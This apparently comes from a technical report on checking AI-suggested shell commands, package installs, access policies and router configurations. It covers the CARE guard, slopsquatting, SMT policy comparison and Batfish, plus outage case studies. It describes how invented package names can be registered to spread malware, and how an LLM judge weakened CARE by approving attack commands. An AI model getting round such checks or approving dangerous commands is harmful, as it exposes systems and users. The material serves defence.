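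False alarms matter more for people than for agents. An agent can check the help text and try again within seconds, but a person has to stop and work out whether the alert is correct. At a minute each, 95 false alarms take about an hour and a half, which is manageable. The greater danger is again that an engineer starts dismissing alerts without reading them. If she dismisses half of them, the check stops about 24 of the 50 invalid commands instead of 48.

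Blocking some commands and only warning about others doesn't fully solve this. With the mix of errors in Althoubi's test, the gate would block 25 of the 50 invalid commands and no valid ones. But it would also give about 23 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only about one warning in five would be correct. Engineers would trust the blocks and have even less reason to read the warnings.

Althoubi reduces the false alarm rate to 7.0% by ignoring options that consist of one dash and several letters, which are hard to recognise in help text. This caused no invalid commands to be missed in the test, because none of them contained such an option. In practice some would be missed, since `find` uses this form for most of its options, and the invented option `-older` would pass without a warning.

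Fixing the false alarms one at a time is a more promising remedy. A valid option that is missing from the list triggers the same alert every time, so the first engineer who confirms that it exists can add it for everyone. It also helps if the alert includes the suspect option. An engineer can look up "`find` has no option `-older`" in a few seconds, but "this command may be invalid" leaves her without anything specific to check.

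### Checking for dangerous commands

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to catch commands that are valid but dangerous. CARE works in three stages:

1. It puts the command into a standard form, undoing simple disguises such as encoded text.
2. It gives the command four scores from 0 to 1, for the type of operation, the files affected, matches with 139 known dangerous patterns, and suspicious structure. The total is 0.3 × operation + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure.
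3. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and blocks it at 0.35 or above. In between, it blocks the command if there is one strong sign of danger, such as writing to a protected file, and otherwise asks a language model to decide.

In one of the researchers' examples, a command sets a script to run when the shell closes. Only the operation score was above zero, at 0.60, so the total was 0.18. CARE passed the command to the model, which blocked it.

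In a test on 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands, CARE blocked 75.9% of the dangerous commands and three (0.9%) of the safe ones. It needed the model for only 23 of the 549 commands. The rules alone blocked the same share of dangerous commands and six safe ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In another test, adding a model to the rules made the guard less effective. Liu and colleagues had the model Qwen3-Coder write 600 commands for attack tasks, then ran them in an isolated environment. Without any guard, 74.8% ran successfully. The rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, but adding the model raised it to 52.5%, because the model approved some commands that the rules would have stopped. The model that judged the commands was also Qwen3-Coder, which may be too likely to approve commands like its own. A company that mainly wants to prevent damage could reasonably use only the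 rules.

False alarms are a problem here too. The researchers calculate that if 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, CARE catches 76, misses 24 and wrongly blocks about 90 safe ones. On three other collections, however, its false alarm rate was between 8% and 13%. Some of the safe commands there contained alarming words that administrators use every day, such as `rm`, which deletes files. At a false alarm rate of 10%, CARE would wrongly block 990 safe commands while catching the same 76 dangerous ones.

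### Valid commands that do the wrong thing

Neither CARE nor Althoubi's verifier compares the command with what the engineer asked for, so both would treat deleting the recent logs much like deleting the old ones. A command that gives all-staff access to the sales folder would also pass if its syntax and options were right, so for permission changes it is better to work out who would gain access.

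One possible solution is for the engineer to write down her purpose in a form that software can compare with the command. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) uses a restricted language where "delete directory at /home/mydata/web" and "delete files in /home/mydata/web" are different requests. A model could easily confuse the two in ordinary English. The method takes extra work, though, and if the engineer states her purpose wrongly, the wrong command passes.

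Previewing the effect is simpler when the program allows it. Replacing `-delete` with `-ls` in the `find` command lists the matching files with their dates and deletes nothing. An engineer who sees last week's dates will know immediately that something is wrong. The assistant could give the preview command first and the deletion command only after she has confirmed the list.

*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) describes testing an assistant in advance by running two commands and having a language model compare their outputs. It reports 95% confidence in determining whether the commands do the same thing. The method requires a command known to be right, which the engineer at the price server doesn't have.

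### Invented package names

Many commands install packages, which are ready-made software from a public registry. PyPI, the main registry for the programming language Python, lets anyone register an unused name. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register it and wait for people to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The command would have failed if the name were still unregistered, but now it installs malware. Althoubi's verifier wouldn't detect this because the install program and its options are real.

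*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) collected 199,840 answers that five models gave to programming questions in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist. The best commercial model in a comparable 2024 study had a rate of 3.59%, so newer models haven't obviously solved the problem. All five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registers one of those names can reach users of several companies' models.

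Attackers seem to have made little use of invented names so far. Of 2,282 such names, 25 appeared in a registry within about six months, and Churilov found evidence of malware in only one of those. Researchers also register invented names to keep them from attackers. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that period. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to rule out a modest one. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used to host malware.

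Small models that people run on their own computers can be much worse at naming real packages. *Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) asked Qwen models for commands to install packages for the programming language Go. For one set of questions, 53.6% of the packages the smallest model named didn't exist, and compressing the model heavily to save memory raised this to 98.8%. A company that runs a small model to keep its data private should test how often the model makes up packages before employees rely on it.

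Looking up the name in the registry catches packages that don't exist, but not those an attacker has already registered. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) combined this look-up with a program that evaluates existing packages by features such as the number of maintainers. The two checks together gave 179 warnings, many about the same few names. Half of the warnings were for names that existed on PyPI. This probably overstates the danger, because 36 of those warnings were for `pil`, which is the correct name for importing the real package Pillow, though not for installing it. Churilov had to remove many such cases from earlier results.

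A stricter solution is to let company machines install only packages on a reviewed internal list. Installing a package with an invented name then fails, even if an attacker has registered that name. Employees have to wait when they need a new package, so the company needs to review requests quickly or people will look for ways around the list.

### Commands that a person copies from a chat

Althoubi's verifier and CARE both run between an agent and its shell, so they don't check commands that an engineer copies into her own terminal. A tool could check copied commands in the chat window, as the engineer pastes them, or in the shell before it runs them.

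The chat software has the engineer's question and can warn her before she copies anything. But it usually can't detect which programs and versions are on her machine, so it may approve an option that her version lacks. She may also get the command from another chatbot, in which case this software wouldn't check it.

In March 2026, Apple added a warning to macOS for commands pasted into Terminal, mainly to stop scams that trick people into running harmful commands. According to Apple, as reported in MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026), the warning appears when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website or chat agent. The user can choose "Paste Anyway" unless macOS recognises known malware.

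This may help a new user, but an administrator who works in Terminal every day is unlikely to see the warning. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* (2026) says it was unclear at launch which commands triggered it. *Apple добавляет предупреждение о ClickFix-атаках в терминал macOS* (2026), from the Russian security magazine Хакер, cites a user who saw the warning only once per session and did not see it again when they tried a command to delete the whole disk. Showing the warning once avoids annoying people, but they may paste a dangerous command after it has already appeared.

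The shell is the best place for Althoubi's checks because it has access to the installed programs and receives every command, whether the engineer pastes or types it. The checks have to run in the shell of the machine that the command will change. If she connects from her laptop to the price server, the laptop's shell receives only the command that opens the connection. The company would therefore have to install the checks on every server. It would also have to let engineers override a false alarm during an emergency.

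### Trial runs in a disposable copy

A trial run can show what a command does without putting the live system at risk. The engineer copies the relevant files and settings into an isolated environment, runs the command there, compares the files before and after, and discards the copy. On the price server, the engineer would see that `-mtime -30` deletes the recent logs.

For *KaliBench*, Li and colleagues had a language model check the commands in the test set, then ran them in a container, an isolated environment that is quick to create and delete. Running them exposed errors in 11.95% of the commands. People then reviewed cases that the best model had got wrong and found that another 4.9% of the set was invalid. Some of those commands swapped the input and output, or used an option with a different effect from the one requested. Since the reviewers looked only at suspicious cases, there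 may have been more invalid commands.

The container also lacked many of the files and addresses that the commands mentioned. Li and colleagues had to ignore the resulting errors and reject only commands whose output indicated a nonexistent program or invalid option. An administrator who tests commands on an incomplete copy of a system has the same problem. A good command may fail there because a file is missing, and a command that does nothing there may be dangerous on a system that has the files.

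Even a test on a complete copy of the logs can mislead the engineer, because ordinary copying gives every file today's date. The correct command would then delete none of the copies, while the wrong one would delete them all. To avoid this, she has to preserve the original dates when she copies the files, which is easy if she thinks of it.

Other conditions are harder to reproduce. CARE's isolated environment had no outside network and stopped each command after 30 seconds, so an attack that needed more time or another server would have failed there. Clearing the hotel site's whole price cache would also look harmless in a copy of the site, because it has no visitors to overload the database.

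## Checking changes to access settings

A trial run is a poor test of a change to access settings. The people meant to gain access can open the folder whether or not the change also lets others in, and the trial doesn't show who else can open it. Software can check this before anyone makes the change by treating the old and new settings as logical formulas and comparing them. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) describes the addition of such a comparison to IAM Access Analyzer, the company's tool for examining access settings. The tool uses an engine called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (2018).

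### What an access policy is

An access policy is a list of statements about who may do what. In AWS's policy language, each statement allows or denies a principal (who is asking) an action (such as reading a file) on a resource (such as a folder). It can also add conditions, such as requiring the request to come from the company's network. The service grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it, regardless of the order of the statements.

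Even a short policy can be hard to judge by reading it. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a university lets everyone read all the files in a course folder but denies students the exam answers. This makes the class roster public and lets anyone who isn't a student read the answers. In another of their examples, a message queue should accept messages from only one source. With a slightly different operator, the condition applies only when a request states its source, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out.

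### A suggestion that opens a folder to all engineers

Suppose only the pricing team at the hotel-booking site can read a folder called `bookings`. The search team needs to read it too, and an administrator asks an AI assistant how to arrange that. The assistant suggests adding the group `engineers`, which contains the 14 members of the search team and 886 other people. In simplified form, the old policy is:

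`allow pricing to read bookings/*`

The new policy is:

`allow pricing, engineers to read bookings/*`

The star stands for any file in the folder. Zelkova turns a policy into a formula with one variable for each part of a request. Here `p` is the principal, `a` is the action and `r` is the resource. Each group counts as a single principal to keep the example short. The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

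Old: `p = pricing ∧ a = read ∧ r starts with bookings/`

New: `(p = pricing ∨ p = engineers) ∧ a = read ∧ r starts with bookings/`

The check has to determine whether there is a request that the new policy allows and the old one did not. In symbols, it looks for values that make this formula true:

`New ∧ ¬Old`

An SMT solver does the search. This is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none, and it can handle text, numbers and network addresses. The steps are simple enough to follow by hand:

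1. `New` is true only if the action is `read` and the file is in `bookings`.
2. For such a request, `Old` is false only if the principal isn't `pricing`.
3. The only other principal that `New` allows is `engineers`.

The solver could therefore return the request `p = engineers, a = read, r = bookings/2026-09.csv`. This one request proves that the new policy gives additional access, so the check fails.

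The solver can prove that no such request exists, whereas an ordinary test covers only the requests that somebody thought to try. It does this without trying requests one at a time, which would be impractical because a file can have almost any name. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. It returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or can't handle part of a policy, and a company should treat that result as a failed check.

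### A rewording that passes

Now suppose the assistant rewrites the old policy like this:

`allow everyone to read bookings/*`

`deny everyone except pricing to read bookings/*`

A text check that looks for the word "everyone" would raise an alarm. As a formula, however, the policy is:

`(a = read ∧ r starts with bookings/) ∧ ¬(p ≠ pricing ∧ a = read ∧ r starts with bookings/)`

For any request to read a file in this folder, the part after ¬ blocks every principal except `pricing`. The old policy already gave the pricing team access, so `New ∧ ¬Old` can't be true and the check passes. The rewording isn't an improvement, because a later editor who deleted the second line would open the folder to everyone. The check would flag that deletion, though.

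A small edit can also greatly widen access. In an example on AWS's security blog, the existing policy lets employees start and stop a server only if its owner tag matches their username. The new policy lists the same two actions but omits the tag condition, and the check returns FAIL. An administrator who compared only the lists of actions would see no difference.

### What the administrator should see

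A bare "FAIL" isn't much help to an administrator who wanted to give someone access and expected the policy to allow more. She needs to know who else would gain access. In 2018, Backes and colleagues still listed showing users a concrete request as future work. A single request also gives no idea of scale, because the solver would return much the same answer if `engineers` had one member or 900. A useful message would be:

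> This change lets 900 people in `engineers` read every file in `bookings`. Only 14 of them are on the search team. For example, an engineer on the payments team could read `bookings/2026-09.csv`.

The solver supplies the kind of request, and the numbers come from the company's staff directory, not from the assistant. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes how Access Analyzer condenses a complicated policy into short statements of who has access. These statements could help software write such a message.

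### Testing the change against a stated purpose

The weakness of comparing against the old policy is that it flags the access people want as well as the access they don't. If the assistant had correctly suggested adding only the search team, the change would still have failed the check.

The remedy is to state the purpose of the change and compare the new policy with that. For the folder, the purpose is that only the search team may gain access, and only to read. Software can express this as a policy that sets the outer limit:

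Purpose: `(p = pricing ∨ p = search) ∧ a = read ∧ r starts with bookings/`

The solver then looks for a request that makes `New ∧ ¬Purpose` true. The same tool can run this test if a company submits a reference policy in place of the existing policy. AWS's technical reference, *CheckNoNewAccess*, points to sample reference policies for this use.

| Proposed policy | Compared with the old policy | Compared with the purpose |
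|---|---|---|
| Adds all engineers | Fails | Fails |
| Adds the search team | Fails | Passes |
| Adds the search team and lets it delete files | Fails | Fails |
| Replaces the pricing team with the search team | Fails | Passes |
| Rewords the old policy | Passes | Passes |

Comparing the new policy with the purpose distinguishes the correct suggestion from the one that gives all engineers access. But it also passes a policy that locks out the pricing team and a rewording that never gives the search team access. The reverse check, `Purpose ∧ ¬New`, finds both mistakes because it is true for any request that the purpose requires but the new policy refuses.

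Comparing changes with their stated purpose can raise far fewer false alarms than comparing them with the old policy. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 AI instructions a month in the earlier example change access settings. Four are wrong and give too much access, and 150 of the 196 correct ones give someone new access on purpose. Comparing them with the old policy raises 154 alerts, fewer than 3% of which point to a mistake. Comparing them with their purpose flags the four wrong changes and any correct ones whose purpose was written down badly. If 5% of the correct changes have a badly written purpose, there are about 14 alerts, four of which point to a mistake. Writing down 200 purposes at a minute each takes a little over three hours a month. AWS also charges for each check for new access, according to its *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*.

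Few administrators can write a purpose as a formula. *Access Control Verification for Everyone*, a talk about Access Analyzer, makes the same point about AWS's customers. It describes how the tool instead finds out who has access and has the customer say whether that was intended. This is easier, but an administrator who trusts the assistant may simply confirm everything. A form with three fields (who, which action, which folder) would be almost as easy, and software could build the formula from it. She should fill it in from the search team's request before she reads the assistant's answer, because otherwise she may copy "engineers" from that answer into the form, and the wrong suggestion will pass the check.

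A company can also set permanent limits that don't depend on the purpose of each change. AWS (2024) added checks for public access and for access to critical resources. These checks are well worth having, but a check for public access would pass the `engineers` suggestion because all 900 people work for the company.

### How often models write wrong access policies

Current models write valid access policies much more often than correct ones. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) asked models to turn 375 written requirements into policies in Cedar, a language designed to allow this kind of logical analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar for 97.87% of the requirements and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for all of them. But only 33.60% of Astra's policies and 30.67% of Opus 5's passed every check on what they should allow and refuse.

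Suppose a finance manager may pay invoices only in business hours, and each invoice must have been approved unless the manager is on the corporate network. A model could easily make the mistake of writing the network exception as a separate rule. The result is valid Cedar, but it also lets a manager on the corporate network pay invoices at midnight. The solver can expose the mistake with a single request from a finance manager on the corporate network outside business hours.

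The failure rate covers all failed policies, which could be too strict as well as too broad. Software generated the checks, and reviewers examined only a sample of them, so some failures may come from a different reading of an ambiguous requirement. The requirements also combined several conditions and exceptions, so they were harder to meet than a request to add a team to a folder.

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna 200 requirements for which the correct policy was already known. Working alone, the model wrote a policy that allowed exactly the right requests in 132 cases (66%). The researchers then used a system that breaks each requirement into small statements for a person or another model to approve, uses those statements to calculate upper and lower limits on access, and returns each failed check to the model. With this system, the model wrote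 178 correct policies (89%).

Of the remaining errors, three were runs that didn't finish, and 19 were policies that passed every check but were still wrong because the limits were wrong. In 17 of those 19, the limits required access that the correct policy denies. A solver can prove that a policy fits its stated purpose, but that proof doesn't prevent excess access if someone stated the purpose too broadly.

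Models also drop the conditions that keep access narrow. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) used single prompts to ask a Claude model for policies in Rego, another policy language. It produced policies for only 77 of 372 statements. Among those, it got 5 of 8 prohibitions wrong and left out 3 of 5 ownership conditions (such as "their own records") and 4 of 9 status conditions (such as "pending"). These samples are too small to give reliable error rates, but they show kinds of error that matter. The researchers also describe models turning "the assigned nurse" into any nurse, which is the same mistake as giving all engineers access when only the search team needs it. Compilers and style checkers pass such policies because the code itself is valid.

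Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's own system looks for phrases such as "their own" in the requirement and rejects any policy that lacks a matching condition. Its policies for the same statements were not missing any ownership or status conditions. Checking for phrases takes less work than stating the purpose formally, but it only covers phrases that someone has thought of.

Vague requests cause some of the errors. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) tested GPT-4 on loose descriptions of 47 AWS policies. Most of the policies GPT-4 wrote allowed some requests that the intended policy refused and refused others that it allowed. On inspection, the generated policies were too broad. More precise, structured descriptions gave better results in most cases. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer models face the same difficulty when an administrator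 asks for "access for the search team" without naming the folder or the action.

Solver checks can also help a model correct itself. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that got 42.93% of the 375 policies right. This rose to 64.00% when the model could try again after seeing descriptions of the failed checks, with example requests. Telling it only that it had failed added about 2 points. When a policy fails a check, an administrator should therefore paste the example request into the chat and then run the check again, since many of the model's second attempts were still wrong.

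In these experiments, models wrote whole policies, usually from scratch. The experiments didn't test AWS's check on AI suggestions for changing an existing policy, so we don't know what share of wrong suggestions it would stop in ordinary office use. The formula guarantees that the check would flag a policy that adds all engineers when the purpose names only the search team.

### Access that the comparison misses

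People can gain access to a folder without any change to its policy. Suppose the administrator correctly adds the search team, and a month later a manager adds 300 contractors to the `search` group. The policy's text is the same, so comparing it with the earlier version shows no difference, but 300 more people can read the bookings. A company should therefore treat a change to a group as a change to access, and list the folders that new members could open.

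Copies are harder to track. If a nightly program copies `bookings` into a reporting folder that all engineers can read, the policy on the original folder protects very little. To find such copies, the company needs a record of where its data goes, which comparing policies doesn't produce.

People can also gain access indirectly, through several systems. An engineer who can't read `bookings` may be allowed to start a server that can, and then copy the files from there. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, a paper on AWS's cloud, notes that preventing people from gaining extra rights often requires analysing how resources in different services are related. If an AI assistant suggests letting engineers start servers, the comparison with the old policy will flag that as new access, but it won't show that engineers could use a server to read the `bookings` folder.

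Finally, someone responsible for the folder still has to decide whether the search team should have the data at all, because the solver has no information about that.

### Why the check belongs on the change

The comparison uses only the two policies, so its result is the same whether the new policy came from an engineer, an AI agent or an administrator who copied it from a chat. This is its main advantage over agent controls, which don't apply when a person makes the change. The setting involved in the Meta incident isn't public, so it is unclear whether this check would have stopped it.

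The check has to be hard to skip. AWS lets an administrator run it as an optional step while editing a policy, but people in a hurry will often skip it. AWS also describes a stricter arrangement where a developer submits the policy to a shared code repository and software runs the check automatically. If the policy passes, deployment continues. Otherwise, the developer can revise it first.

That arrangement protects the folder only if nobody can change the policy another way. The administrator in the earlier all-staff example typed a command straight into her terminal, which would have bypassed it. The company would have to remove her right to change policies directly and keep a separate account for emergencies. The company could run the comparison immediately after each emergency change, but by then people may already have copied files.

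An attacker can't use clever wording to get past the comparison, as they could with a text check, because the solver covers every possible request. It would be easier to change the purpose that the new settings are checked against. Someone who can edit the reference policy could add `engineers` to it, and the harmful change would then pass. A second person should approve edits to reference policies, and the administrator should confirm unusual access requests with the folder's owner.

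## Checking network configuration

Comparing access policies requires only the old policy and the new one. Checking a change to a router, a device that passes data between parts of a network, usually requires more, because the effect also depends on the settings of the other routers. A useful check has to work out what all the routers would do together.

### What a router configuration does

Data crosses a network in small packets, each with a destination address. A router looks up the address in its forwarding table and either sends the packet to a neighbouring router or drops it. Engineers usually write a configuration file rather than the table itself. The file contains filters, a few fixed routes, and rules for exchanging routes with other routers. Routers announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and each one calculates its table from the announcements it receives.

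A configuration line can be right for one router but harmful to the network. Fogel, Fung and colleagues give an example in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, based on a large university's network. An operator wants to let a customer reach a private network attached to router 2 but keep out everyone behind router 3. The operator adds a line to router 3 that drops all traffic for the private network, and the line works as intended on that router.

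Another reasonable configuration line makes router 3 announce its fixed routes, including the one that drops traffic, to the other routers. Router 1, which also serves the customer, now has two equally good routes to the private network and splits the traffic between them. Router 2 delivers its share and router 3 drops the rest. The customer's connections fail some of the time, but a retry will probably work, so the fault can go unnoticed. An AI assistant that had only router 3's file couldn't have predicted this.

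### How Batfish models a network

Fogel and colleagues built a tool called Batfish to find such faults before anyone applies the change. It works in four stages:

1. It reads the configuration files of all the routers and translates them into one common format, since each manufacturer has its own.
2. It simulates the exchange of routes until nothing changes any more, which gives the forwarding table that each router would have. The user can specify which links are down, to find out what would happen in a failure.
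3. It takes a question about the network and searches for a packet that breaks the requirement. It either confirms that there is none or returns one as a counterexample.
4. It traces the counterexample through the network and reports which route or filter line affected it at each router.

In the university example, Batfish gives an example of a packet sent from router 1 to the private network that arrives by one path but is lost on the other. It then identifies the relevant configuration line on router 3.

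Slides from NANOG (2019), a network operators' group, list checks that engineers can run with Batfish, such as whether all clients can reach the DNS server, which translates website names into addresses. Batfish covers every client and kind of packet by working with sets of packets, whereas a test from one laptop covers only one of each. For example, 256 neighbouring addresses can share their first 24 binary digits, so 24 yes-or-no tests, one per digit, describe the whole group.

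Brown, Fogel and colleagues report in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (2023) that the current version of Batfish analyses networks of thousands of devices within minutes. Its main weakness is that it runs a model of the routers instead of their actual software. Manufacturers don't document what happens in many odd cases, such as when a line refers to a filter that nobody has defined. The developers now test such cases in an emulator, but they don't guarantee that the model is always right.

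Batfish also raises false alarms. When an engineer checks whether an office can reach a server, Batfish may report a failure because the network correctly drops packets with forged sender addresses. Brown and colleagues warn that many such results can hide a real fault. They think it is unreasonable to expect engineers to rule out every uninteresting case in advance, so somebody has to spend time sorting the results when a company first adopts the tool.

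### Sending counterexamples back to the model

A counterexample can also help an AI model correct its own configuration. Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, tried this early on with GPT-4. Their loop had these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a configuration.
2. Batfish checks the syntax, and then other checks compare the configuration's behaviour with what the task requires.
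3. A simple program turns each error into plain English, for example that a named filter lets through routes with a certain label when it should block them.
4. GPT-4 tries again. After too many failed attempts, a person takes over.

The first task was to translate one router's configuration from Cisco's format into Juniper's. The translation took about 20 automatic corrections and two from a person. The second task was to configure seven routers so that a customer could reach several internet providers but the providers couldn't reach each other through the customer's network. This task took 12 automatic corrections and two from a person.

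One of the human corrections concerned a filter that should have blocked routes carrying any of four labels. GPT-4 wrote a filter that blocked only routes carrying all four. The researchers gave it a counterexample with a single label, but it didn't fix the filter until a person told it to write a separate rule for each label. GPT-4 also sometimes reintroduced errors it had already fixed, so the whole configuration needed checking again after every attempt.

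When the researchers described a fault in terms of the whole network, GPT-4 alternated between wrong solutions. It did better when they specified requirements for each router and reported errors one router at a time.

Both tasks ended with configurations that passed the checks, which was a good result for 2023. But Mondal and colleagues had to paste the prompts in by hand because they had no automatic access to GPT-4. They also didn't measure how long an engineer would have needed without GPT-4, so the experiment shows that the loop can work but not how much labour it saves.

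### How often newer models repair a network

Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, gave nine models a much harder test. They generated configurations for networks of 20 to 754 routers and planted one to eight kinds of fault in each, for a total of 231 problems. Each model received a map of the network, the configuration files, and a list of symptoms, such as a router that could no longer reach a block of addresses. It had to find the faults and write the corrections.

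Batfish then calculated how the repaired network would behave. A repair counted as a full success only if it restored everything that was broken and broke nothing else. The table shows the five models with the most full successes. The last two columns show shares of all broken requirements, including any the repair broke.

| Model | Full successes | Requirements restored | Requirements newly broken |
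|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 57.8% | 8.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.3% | 44.2% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 55.4% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.9% | 45.4% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 47.2% | 13.9% |

The partial repairs are the most worrying for an engineer who follows a model's advice. If she tests only the connection that users complained about, she may find it working and miss another that the repair has cut. Without a tool like Batfish, she would be better off with Claude 4.5 Opus than with GPT-5.2, since Opus fully repaired almost as many networks and did less than half as much new damage. The difference matters less if she has such a tool, because she would learn of the damage before applying the repair.

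The size of an edit is a poor guide to its danger. On average, the planted faults altered 0.44% of the configuration lines but changed 6.8% of the requirements that the network met, and in the worst case almost half of them. The models did worse on larger networks, and when there were several faults, they often stopped after finding only some of them. About two thirds of the test problems combined at least two kinds of fault by design, so the scores probably understate how well the models would handle one simple request. Newer models may also do better.

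The models had only one attempt, plus a retry if their answer was in the wrong format, and were never given Batfish's results. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that models need a loop with a verifier, but they didn't test one, so we don't know how many of the failed repairs it would fix. With a good list of requirements, such a loop should at least stop most of the harmful repairs.

The networks had 12,700 requirements on average, too many to list by hand, so the researchers derived that list automatically from the healthy network. A company can do much the same by having Batfish compare the network before and after a proposed change and report every difference in where traffic can go. The engineer then only has to write down what should change. However, this preserves any fault the network already has, because the comparison treats it as normal.

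### A valid line and an ambiguous request

*NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that configure networks step by step, starts from the observation that a network can behave wrongly even after a router accepts a command. As with shell commands, a syntax check can't show whether a line does what the engineer wanted.

Suppose a manager at the hotel-booking site asks an engineer to "let the Lisbon office reach the booking servers". A router in front of those servers has this filter, and the first line that matches a packet decides what happens to it:

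`deny Lisbon guest Wi-Fi`

`permit head office`

`deny everyone else`

The engineer passes the request to an AI assistant, which suggests adding `permit Lisbon office`. The office's address range includes its guest Wi-Fi. The new line is valid wherever she puts it, but who gets access depends on its position.

| Position of the new line | Syntax check | Lisbon staff | Lisbon guests |
|---|---|---|---|
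| First | Passes | Can reach the servers | Can reach the servers |
| Second | Passes | Can reach the servers | Blocked |
| Last | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |

The second position looks right, but the manager may have been thinking of contractors who work in Lisbon and use the guest Wi-Fi. A better model can't settle this, because the answer isn't in the request or the configuration. As with access settings, somebody has to write down the intent, for example "Lisbon staff can reach the booking servers, Lisbon guests can't, and nothing else changes." Batfish can then check each part of that sentence.

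Brown and colleagues point out that "set A should reach set B" has at least four meanings, depending on whether it refers to all or only some of the computers on each side. For example, if Lisbon staff can reach only one of ten booking servers, the instruction "Lisbon staff should reach the booking servers" is satisfied if it means some of the servers but violated if it means all of them.

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a prototype that asks the user for the missing information. The model writes the new rule and a short structured description of it. The user confirms the description, and Batfish checks that the rule matches it. Batfish then finds an example whose outcome depends on which of two possible positions the rule takes, and the user picks the outcome she wants. In Lisbon, the question would be whether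 a laptop on the guest Wi-Fi should reach the servers.

In the full method, each answer can rule out half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 existing ones would need at most seven questions. The prototype compares only the top and bottom positions. In a test on a small invented network, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly at the first attempt, but the user had to answer 17 questions to build 14 routing policies. The researchers call their work a toy demonstration, and they haven't shown that busy engineers would answer carefully.

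Evidence from two networks suggests that overlapping filter rules are common. In a large cloud company's network, 69 of 237 filters contained overlapping rules, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 filters had rules that overlapped and conflicted. Many of these conflicts were harmless exceptions to a general rule, and excluding them lowered the share of filters with conflicts to about 18.6%.

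An incident at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, shows how much a valid edit can change. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that Cloudflare wanted its Miami router to stop announcing the addresses of a data centre in Bogotá. Its automation removed the list of Bogotá addresses from several rules. Some of those rules were left with only one condition, that a route be "internal", which matched every route Cloudflare shares within its own network. The router then announced all of those routes to outside networks.

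For 25 minutes, Miami received traffic that should have gone elsewhere. The traffic congested Cloudflare's links, and the router's filters discarded up to about 12 gigabits of it per second. The edit contained only deletions, and Herdes and Strickx say it looks innocent at a glance. Simulating the change and checking the result against a written intent, such as "Miami stops announcing Bogotá's addresses and announces nothing new", would have exposed the problem. Cloudflare said it would add an automatic check for empty or faulty rules before deployment. That should catch a repeat of this mistake, but comparing the announcements before and after a change would catch more kinds of mistakes.

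### When the check itself fails

A company can have the right check in place and still have an accident if the check fails. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook (now Meta), a command meant to assess spare capacity took down every connection in the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug kept it from doing so.

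Facebook's DNS servers were designed to withdraw their routes from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres, because that normally indicates a local fault. This time they all lost contact and withdrew their routes, so nobody outside could find Facebook. Its engineers had lost their normal remote access, their backup access, and many of their tools for investigating outages. They had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022).

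Facebook didn't publish the command or describe the bug, and it declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool. The tool may have wrongly passed the command as safe, or it may not have checked it properly. A company can test for both faults by regularly giving its checking tool dangerous commands in a test mode and confirming that it blocks them. If the tool returns no answer, the check should count as failed, as with access policies.

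Testing the audit tool won't find every bug, so the network also needs a limit that doesn't depend on the tool. For example, separate software could block any command that would disconnect more than a tenth of the backbone at once, even if the command passes the audit. Engineers also need a way to reach the routers without using the network itself, so that they can quickly undo a change that breaks it.

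### Staged rollout and automatic rollback

Cloudflare adopted staged rollouts for its settings after two outages in late 2025. On 18 November, its network had serious failures for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, it failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. In both cases, a settings change had reached data centres in hundreds of cities almost instantly.

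New software at Cloudflare already went through stages, first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Settings skipped this process and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) sets out a plan to treat both in the same way. For each service, the responsible team has to define in advance:

- the measurements that show whether a change has worked, such as the rate of errors;
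- the order and pace of the rollout;
- the steps to take if a measurement goes wrong.

Software then widens the change one stage at a time. If a stage fails, it begins the rollback without waiting for a person.

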